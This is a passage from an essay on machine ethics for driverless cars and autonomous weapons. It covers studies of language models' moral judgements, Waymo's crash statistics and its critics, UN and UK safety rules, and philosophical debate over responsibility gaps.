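Here θ is the model's leaning on the dilemma itself, m is how far the framing shifts that leaning, s sets how decisively the model answers, and σ converts the result into a probability. Suppose θ and s are both 1. If m is 0.5, the model endorses the action 82% of the time under one wording and 62% under the other, so it usually gives the same verdict. If m is 2, it endorses the action 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, so its usual verdict changes although θ is the same. A researcher can estimate θ by posing the dilemma in every wording and separating out the effect of the framing.

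If this is right, the models have steadier moral leanings than Cheung and colleagues' results suggest. That would do little to help someone who asks once and acts on the answer. Engineers could do better, because they can have their software word a question in several ways. They would still have to show that a stable leaning exists.

### Model size and Moral Machine preferences

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 the Moral Machine's dilemmas about driverless cars with failed brakes. Like the website's visitors, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences were often more extreme.

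In January 2026 he published a much larger comparison. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. They ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. He generated 10,000 dilemmas by varying the original nine factors and calculated each model's average marginal component effect (AMCE) for every factor. The distance between a model and the human visitors is:

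D = √(Σₖ (mₖ − hₖ)²)

In this formula, mₖ is the model's AMCE for factor k and hₖ is the visitors'. A distance of zero would mean that the model gave each of the nine factors the same weight as the visitors did on average.

Larger models came closer to the visitors. The best-fitting relation was D ∝ S^−0.10, where D is the distance from the visitors and S is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts the distance by 21%, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, and release date explained none of the rest once Takemoto had allowed for size. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, mainly when they were small. By the fitted figures, reasoning cuts the distance by about a fifth at 10 billion parameters and makes no difference at roughly 500 billion.

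A system can have a smaller distance because it shares the visitors' bias towards people of high status, so a smaller distance is not necessarily an improvement. The following example uses invented figures and only three factors.

| | More lives | Youth | High status | Distance from visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

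Model A differs from the visitors only in ignoring status, and most of them would want a car to ignore it. Model B copies their bias and scores better. Takemoto says that his measure is based on these visitors' preferences, not on a universal moral standard, and that nobody has yet shown what a shorter distance means for real decisions. *Position* (2026) criticizes such tests more broadly because they mostly check whether a model reproduces people's values and seldom whether it applies moral norms correctly to a case.

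Language models may also have biases of their own. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine popular language models and found significant biases about protected attributes, such as sex and race, in all of them. The direction of the bias varied with the model and the dilemma.

The method also has a weakness. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". In his 2026 comparison, Takemoto used the same procedure as in his 2024 study and gave every model identical prompts. The trend he found across 75 configurations is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but part of it could arise because larger models handle the format more consistently.

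### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with co-authors at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a stricter standard in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers for the reasons that make them acceptable. A model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also discusses. They recommend tests designed to expose imitation and tests that could confirm competence.

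Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, devised a test of one minimal requirement, that anyone who weighs wrongs against each other should be able to rank them. A ranking has to be transitive, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. In their example, a model chooses among three military targets of equal value. Attacking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage allied tanks, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no target is the least bad. If it eliminated the worse of two targets at a time, its final choice would depend on which pair it compared first.

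Wasson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok pairs of short stories, each describing a different kind of wrong, and asked which was worse. Each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, producing 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the wrongs matched the model's choices at least half the time on every pair. Only eight sets reached 90%, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or how it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

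When the researchers averaged all of a model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have similar, sensible rankings with physical harm as the worst wrong. None of these rankings matched any of the individual sets for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek or Grok. Averaging can create an order that was never there, as these invented figures show:

| Judgement | Stories in first order | Stories reversed | Average |
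|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B is worse than C | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The answers in the two columns form cycles in opposite directions, but their averages rank A as worst, then B, then C. Averaging over different wordings to remove framing effects can therefore produce a consistent ranking that neither set of answers contains. The same problem could affect Takemoto's distances, because an AMCE is an average over thousands of dilemmas.

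It may be unreasonable to expect transitive judgments where values have no common ranking, a possibility that Cave and colleagues raised about machine ethics in general. People also change their answers when the order changes. But the lack of a ranking cannot justify a firm verdict in one order and the opposite verdict in the other. The more important limitation is that Wasson and colleagues took each model's answer from its first word, before it could reason. Models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions.

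Tests of longer answers have given mixed results. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that nearly all of the 13 models it examined justified their choices in the language of universal principles, which psychologists associate with the highest stages of moral development. In some models the justification did not fit the choice, which the paper calls "moral decoupling".

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined a benchmark for which philosophers had written a checklist of points a good answer to each dilemma should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68% and 72%. Zhu and Lazar thought this scoring was unfair, because nobody puts every relevant consideration into one answer. When they asked the models to write their own checklists, those checklists covered between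 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points and added many the philosophers had left out.

That is good evidence that the models can identify what is at stake, but weaker evidence that they can weigh it, because a long enough list will include most of the right items. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. If such a weak model does that well, the checklist test can't be used to separate good judges from poor ones. Zhu and Lazar claim only partial support for the models' ability to turn competing considerations into a reasonable recommendation.

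### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that such systems reckon rather than judge. Computers reckon by manipulating representations, such as the label "cyclist", with great speed and skill. Judgement, in Smith's sense, also requires a commitment to the things the representations stand for. A person with judgement knows that the label may be wrong, cares whether it is, and gives it up if it does not fit the world. Smith thought machine learning had greatly improved reckoning without bringing machines closer to judgement. He did not rule out that some future machine might have judgement, but he warned against giving reckoning systems work that needs it.

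*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it.

The objection that a machine kills for no reason would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Smith's distinction is more practical because it predicts where mistakes will happen. A system that does not treat its labels as claims about the world that could be wrong will fail when they are wrong. The Uber test car in Tempe kept reclassifying the woman in its path. A human driver who could not tell what was ahead would probably have braked because something was there.

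Defenders of delegation can reply that the people affected need reliable conduct, whatever produces it. A cyclist is safer in front of a car that reckons well than in front of a driver who is capable of judgement but is texting. Smith's account describes people at their best, and much ordinary driving is closer to reckoning. Engineers can also program a car to slow down when its labels keep changing, without making it care about anyone.

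The reply is right about what the cyclist most needs. But a reliable system must also behave well in new situations, and a good record in familiar ones is weaker evidence that it will. Haas and colleagues argue for measuring competence for this reason. In a passage that the University of Alabama at Birmingham quotes from their paper, they call it probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Smith's worry therefore matters more for a drone searching a town than for a car on a mapped motorway, where testers can cover most of what happens.

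### Decisions within a second

Few of these results transfer directly to a car passing a cyclist. The car has no time to compose advice, so neither the checklists nor the ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-4o apply to it. In Takemoto's study, the models that reason at length were so slow that they were given 5,000 dilemmas instead of 10,000. A car also doesn't answer yes-or-no questions, so the bias towards "no" has no obvious counterpart on the road. A bias towards inaction could arise there, and it would matter more in a car at speed than in a drone, which can usually hold fire.

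Written dilemmas also supply the facts, such as that there are two pedestrians and one is a child. A car has to work these out from its sensors while it is moving. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2025 benchmark, EgoNormia, that comes closer to this task. It tests whether models understand physical and social norms in video filmed from a person's point of view, and the best models of the time did far worse than people. That result is more relevant to driving than any essay on a dilemma, although it too measures understanding rather than control of a vehicle.

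Wasson and colleagues tested answers given without reasoning, so their findings matter for machines that must act quickly. The findings suggest how to look for the same fault in a driving network, though they do not show that one has it. An inspector could run a car through a simulated scene and then through its mirror image, with the traffic rules reversed too. If the car gives a cyclist less room in one version, something other than the danger is affecting its choice. The Ethical Decision Head, which never swerved left, would probably have failed such a test.

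Language models could be more useful months earlier, when people write the rules. Suryana and colleagues' program, for example, gave no score to people in the oncoming lane. A model that lists considerations as thoroughly as Zhu and Lazar report might well have pointed out the omission, and the engineers could then have decided what to do about it. A loitering drone with several minutes to spare could also run a model that reasons before it answers, but unless jamming has cut the link, a person could use those minutes to examine the target.

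## Whether a better safety record is enough

If a company's driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, the company can argue that how the cars make decisions hardly matters. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the most evidence of such a safety record. Even if that evidence is sound, people still have to decide whether a better safety record is enough to justify replacing human drivers.

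### Waymo's figures

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was to blame. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from its published percentages.

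| Crashes that injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Anyone seriously or fatally | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| A pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| A cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| A motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The comparison depends on how many crashes human drivers would be expected to have. Waymo has had to report even slight contact that caused damage. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. People seldom report such minor collisions to the police, so Waymo focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

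Waymo's researchers start with police records for the counties where the company operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets because the company has driven few miles on freeways. They count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is equally dangerous, but comparing it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as bad.

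The police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the human injury rate by 0.68. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags. Finally, they adjust for where the taxis drive:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area g × human crash rate in area g)

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.6. If Waymo does 70% of its driving there, the human benchmark it is compared with rises to 4.1. This adjustment is fair if busy streets cause the extra crashes. But if the centre has more crashes because people drive home drunk from its bars, the adjustment makes Waymo look too safe, since a sober human driver would also beat the benchmark on the same streets. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for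 the time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages.

Waymo's advantage remains large when these choices are changed. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected injuries, because the human rate there is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Excluding San Francisco reduces the advantage to 73%.

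### The insurers' study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives a separate estimate, made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and compares the cars with human drivers in the same places.

The main difficulty was deciding which of the self-driving cars' crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers removed duplicates and incidents off the public road, then judged each remaining crash. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers assumed that nobody would have called the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% remained, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

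Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with an injury. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had 4% more crashes, but it had only begun limited operation there in 2024 and the sample was small. Waymo later reported 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles. Although this counts only injury crashes, it makes a special problem with Austin's roads unlikely.

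The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because Waymo's page shows 90% fewer injury crashes there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may be lower because reportable crashes are not defined consistently. The gap between the two figures is a reason to trust the general finding more than any city's exact percentage.

The two sources agree closely on injuries, but they are not fully independent because IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, which the company discloses voluntarily. Other companies do not disclose their mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate for them. Waymo's good record is poor evidence about a competitor with different sensors and software.

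### Koopman's criticisms

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars since the 1990s, is probably the best-known critic of concluding from such figures that the cars are safe. He set out much of his case in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022). He objects that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting, or driving old cars without automatic emergency braking.

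In a hypothetical case where impaired people do 5% of the driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else, the average crash rate is 1.45 times that of an unimpaired driver. A machine 20% safer than average would then be 16% more dangerous than an unimpaired driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles unimpaired people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. It points instead to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

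For injuries, this reply and the size of the gap are enough to answer the criticism. By Waymo's figures, careful drivers would have to be more than five times safer than average to match its cars. The criticism is stronger for deaths, because around 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver.

Koopman has also warned that a software update can change how a car drives, so miles driven on an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Waymo answers that researchers have long pooled different versions when studying features such as emergency braking, and that smaller samples would make real differences harder to detect. Waymo drove nearly four-fifths of its miles after January 2025, so most of its data is fairly recent, but pooled figures could still hide a fault introduced by the latest update.

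A good average also doesn't excuse dangerous driving in a particular situation. Austin's school district recorded about 20 occasions in the 2025–26 school year when Waymo cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Some happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this, and in December 2025 it issued a recall. No child was hurt, so the incidents don't appear in the injury table. In a 2024 paper with the legal scholar William Widen, Koopman argued that the definition of safety should include obeying legal and ethical constraints, as well as keeping total risk low.

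Waymo disagrees with him less on this point than its publicity might suggest. The company says on its page that the comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It decides that before each release, through a separate process.

Other critics point out that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people in them to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study, along with the absence of freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Waymo replies convincingly that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. Waymo has no comparable answer about freeways, and the present figures don't show how its cars perform there.

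### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are what most people worry about, but they are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles say little about them. Let λ be the number of deaths per mile of human driving, and suppose a fleet has driven m miles without any. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as people, the chance of such a clean record would be e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer, that chance must be no more than 5%:

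e^(−λm) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ 3 / λ

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, the fleet would need 250 million miles without a death. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | about 395 million |
| 2 | about 525 million |
| 3 | about 650 million |

Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles, but people have died in crashes involving them. News reports described two such crashes in 2025. In San Francisco in January, a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, in September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian, and another driver then struck him and fled.

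Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. Its percentages imply one crash with a serious or fatal injury in Phoenix, two in the San Francisco area and none elsewhere, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. The count leaves out crashes on freeways, crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and crashes for which the company could not get a police report.

Human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles at the national rate. An equally dangerous fleet would still have two or fewer deaths 37% of the time by chance. Two deaths are therefore consistent with Waymo being either much safer than human drivers or no safer.

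Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but leaving both out would be fair only if the human rate also left out deaths for which the human driver was blameless. If that halved the human rate, the fleet would need to drive 500 million miles without causing a death to show that it was safer. The figure of 1.2 is also only a rough guide, because it counts people killed and includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes on city streets.

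Serious injuries offer some indirect evidence about deaths, because the same kinds of crash cause both. Driverless cars had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Still, a machine could avoid nearly all ordinary crashes but occasionally fail in a way that is usually fatal, and it would take far more driving to find out whether these cars do.

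Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations cover only fatal crashes, they can show deaths the software would have prevented, but not any deaths it would cause on journeys that a human driver completed safely.

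### The competent and careful driver

Lawmakers can't wait for 500 million miles of driving before deciding whether to allow a new car. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum that writes technical rules for vehicles adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. It must support this with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, and keep reporting on the cars after it sells them. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must also examine how the company manages safety, and that each vehicle must record data that investigators can use.

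The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company might claim that its taxi can pass cyclists safely on the mapped streets of one city. It would have to show that the car detects bicycles early enough, allows for a swerve, leaves adequate room and stays within the mapped area. Each of these points needs its own evidence, and an assessor can look for the weakest. If the detection tests included no cargo bikes or tricycles, the company has not shown that the taxi can pass their riders safely, however good its other evidence is.

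Unlike a crash record, a safety case can expose a danger before anybody gets hurt. It also deals with Koopman's point about updates, since the company can revise the argument for each new version. But the company writes it, and a hazard that nobody thought of will be missing. Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to challenge the argument, and results on the road have to be able to overturn it.

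The UN rules give manufacturers considerable freedom. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, recorded in its report of a March 2026 meeting that the drafts relied more on the safety case and later monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they had applied it, and no method would count as better than another. This is sensible when the technology is changing quickly, but two companies could define the careful driver differently and each pass by its own definition.

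The rules also reportedly bar systems that go on learning while in use. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the American road safety agency listed the main parts of one draft, mentions no such ban. The reason for one would be that a safety case describes a particular system, and would stop being true if the car later learned to drive differently. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), from the same UN forum, had already recommended that AI updates should not significantly alter a certified function without a new certification. Under that approach, a company can still learn from its fleet if it tests and certifies the result before installing it.

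The forum passed two texts. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations received this text on 28 July, and its notice gives those countries six months to object before the text counts as adopted (United Nations, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation, which each country can choose to write into its own law. The United States takes part under the second system, so the standard does not yet bind Waymo in the cities where it has built its safety record.

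### Britain's draft principles

Britain has tried to describe the careful driver in more detail. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to ensure driverless cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. The government published draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026).

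The draft proposes holding driverless cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver and no higher, on the grounds that this is already above the average and a stricter test would delay the benefits. It sets no numerical target, because a few trial vehicles could not produce enough data to show whether a company had met one. Officials would instead judge how the cars behave, such as whether they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather.

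In British law, Principle 10 would settle Koopman's complaint about the average driver. A company comparing its cars with people would have to use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's current benchmark would not qualify. The company has a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger ahead, but it uses the model to test how its software avoids collisions and has no crash rate for such drivers.

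Principle 6 says that driverless cars should improve safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The German rule requires a positive balance of risks, which would allow a large gain for motorists to outweigh a loss for cyclists unless another rule prevented it. The British wording is better on this point, although "disproportionate" is ambiguous. It might forbid any increase in risk for cyclists, or only one that was large compared with the benefit to everyone else.

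The government also commissioned six workshops in three places to find out what the public thought of the standard. Participants moderately supported it, and more so when they learned that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. They often found its wording ambiguous. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as keeping a suitable speed, and one suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark. Earlier research by DG Cities, a consultancy, had found that setting the standard above that of a careful driver could significantly increase public support.

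The six workshops suggest that people judge a driver partly by conduct and would be dissatisfied with a crash rate alone, though they cannot establish what a whole country wants. The government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. But a machine might pass the advanced test and then make a mistake that no examiner had thought to look for, because no human candidate would make it.

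### From a lower total to permission

Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American road safety officials, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He is right that it is unreasonable to require perfection. But even if driverless cars reduce the total harm, they will harm some people who would have been safe with human drivers, and those people may have a complaint.

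Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and driverless cars would kill 30. Some of those 30 would have died anyway, but others would be new victims, such as a pedestrian whom any ordinary driver would have seen. Her family would not be comforted to learn that the cars had saved more than 70 strangers.

The usual reply is that, on the morning of the crash, the pedestrian too was safer than she would have been among human drivers. The same reasoning supported general programming under the German rules. The philosopher Johann Frick defended its general form in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), arguing that people can justify a risky policy to each person by the prospects it gave that person in advance. Most people accept this for vaccines that save many children and very rarely harm one. It also partly answers the objection that the pedestrian never agreed to the machine,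 since she never agreed to the human drivers either.

The reply works only if her risk really did fall. These invented figures show how a lower total can hide the opposite:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 12 |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 10 |
| Cyclists | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 30 |

Cyclists face a 60% higher risk, so nobody can tell them that the change improved their own chances. They would have good reason to reject it, especially since the people in the cars get most of the benefit. A regulator should require the makers to reduce the danger to cyclists before expanding the service, even if the overall safety record is excellent.

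In Waymo's own figures, injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80%, so on present evidence each of these groups gains. Smaller groups could still lose without anyone noticing. Wheelchair users, for example, are few enough that a serious rise in their risk would barely alter the figure for pedestrians. Principle 6 can protect such groups only if someone counts their injuries separately.

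Machines also make errors that people find strange. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A person who had just hit someone would almost certainly not have driven on.

An injury is no worse for the victim because its cause was unfamiliar, so these errors should not count extra in the total. But they do affect how far the total can be trusted. Experienced cyclists know roughly how human drivers go wrong and leave room for it, but they can't prepare for a mistake that no person makes. One fault can also affect every car with the same software. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city on the same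 evening. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, and these largely average out from year to year, whereas a single software update could end a whole fleet's good record.

The argument against all this caution is that human drivers will injure people in the meantime. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If Waymo's cities had kept its cars off the road until somebody could prove that they caused fewer deaths, and people had driven the same miles instead, there would have been about 840 more crashes with injuries, according to the company's benchmark. Nobody could have produced that proof either, because it requires data from the cars driving on the road.

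This calculation assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, and the cars also travel empty between customers. At Waymo's injury rates, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before total injuries rose, so the conclusion holds even if they add a good deal of traffic.

The argument from delay is much weaker for a company without such a record. RAND assumed that the cars were already safer than people, which a new operator still has to show. The argument also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place, since keeping the cars away from school buses while engineers fix the software delays very little of the benefit. On the city streets where Waymo already drives, the injury evidence is strong enough that banning its cars until the figures on deaths are conclusive would probably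 hurt more people than it protected. Regulators have no basis for concluding the same about a competitor that won't publish its mileage.

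## Whether supervision works and who answers for harm

Even a fleet with Waymo's record injures some people, and they or their families will ask who is responsible. If someone was supervising the machine, they are the obvious candidate. Companies and legislators often rely on supervisors to catch the machine's mistakes and to take responsibility for any they miss. Critics suspect that many supervisors prevent little harm and mainly take the blame.

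### The responsibility gap

Matthias, a philosopher then at the University of Kassel, named the underlying problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

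Matthias thought machine learning upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower keeps adjusting itself to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody could have predicted what it would do. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the long wait isn't an ordinary defect. Nobody foresaw or controlled what the machine did, which leaves a responsibility gap. Matthias saw only two options, to accept such gaps or to give up learning machines, and he thought the second was unrealistic.

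The lift example has a weakness. The manufacturer could not predict that particular wait, but it could predict that a lift free to experiment would sometimes strand somebody, and it could have programmed a maximum waiting time. Driverless cars also differ from the lift if their developers finish training the software before installing it, because tests of a network that no longer changes can show roughly where it fails.

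Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007), nine years before his argument about respect for enemies. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow considered who could stand trial in the pilot's place.

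The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and it can make choices they did not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by launching the weapon, much as gunners accept that a shell may land off target. But the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less she controls whom it kills. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment has to make the offender suffer. Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commanders to fully control but too young to answer for what he does. He held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

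He thinks requiring an operator to approve each attack would solve the problem only for a while, because the pressures of speed and jamming would push armies to drop the requirement. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer that has already marked the aircraft on her screen as friendly or hostile.

The argument works best for a weapon with something like a will of its own, and Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were more like artillery. Suppose a drone mistakes lorries for tanks in 2% of its trials. Its commander cannot predict which attack will go wrong, but others can rightly blame her for taking the risk if she sends it over a road full of refugees. They cannot fairly blame her for a failure that did not show up in thorough trials, though an army that skipped the trials cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. This leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility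 than Sparrow feared.

### Does the gap matter?

The law can hold people liable for harm they did not control. Courts already make employers pay for their employees' negligence, and can make manufacturers pay for defective products even when nobody was careless. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) distinguishes three gaps that an accident can leave, following the European Commission's expert group. There may be nobody to pay (a compensation gap), nobody to explain publicly what happened (an accountability gap), or nobody to blame (a culpability gap). Legislators can close the compensation gap by naming someone who must pay, and they can order a company to explain itself, but they cannot make a person blameworthy for something she could not have prevented.

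Some philosophers think that people could volunteer to take responsibility for harm a machine causes. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, considers whether someone could do this just by saying so. A company director who did might owe the victim an apology and an explanation, but it is harder to see how her declaration could make her deserve punishment.

Peter Königs accepts that culpability gaps may occur but does not find them very worrying. A machine's autonomy does not excuse a careless engineer or a reckless company, so on his account a gap remains only where everyone took proper care. Such gaps can also arise with medicines, aircraft and other complex products. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, reduces the gap to the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them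 responsible. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces the difficulty to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. People blame each other partly to discourage harm, and they lose that benefit if there is nobody to blame. He is right about the incentive, but he weakens his case against Königs by saying that only autonomy resembling free will creates a gap. No car or drone in use has that kind of autonomy, so by his definition no gap exists yet. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that companies must publicly accept the consequences before they release a machine, because afterwards they can claim to have had no say in what it did.

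Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, such as a doctor's choice between two patients who need the same ventilator. People can convince themselves that the choice was not tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. A machine feels no guilt, so letting it choose spares everyone that burden, provided people do not then look for someone to blame. Danaher suggests that social insurance funds could compensate anyone the machine harms.

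Companies could describe any embarrassing decision as tragic and blame the machine. Danaher recognises this danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice. But he also thinks an opaque system may sometimes be preferable, because it spares people from seeing how it weighed one claim against another. In ordinary traffic, that opacity would be a serious loss, because a cyclist can object to her share of the risk only if she can find out what it is. His argument is more persuasive for the rare crash that the German ethics commission left unsettled, in which someone will die whatever the car does.

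### How well people supervise machines

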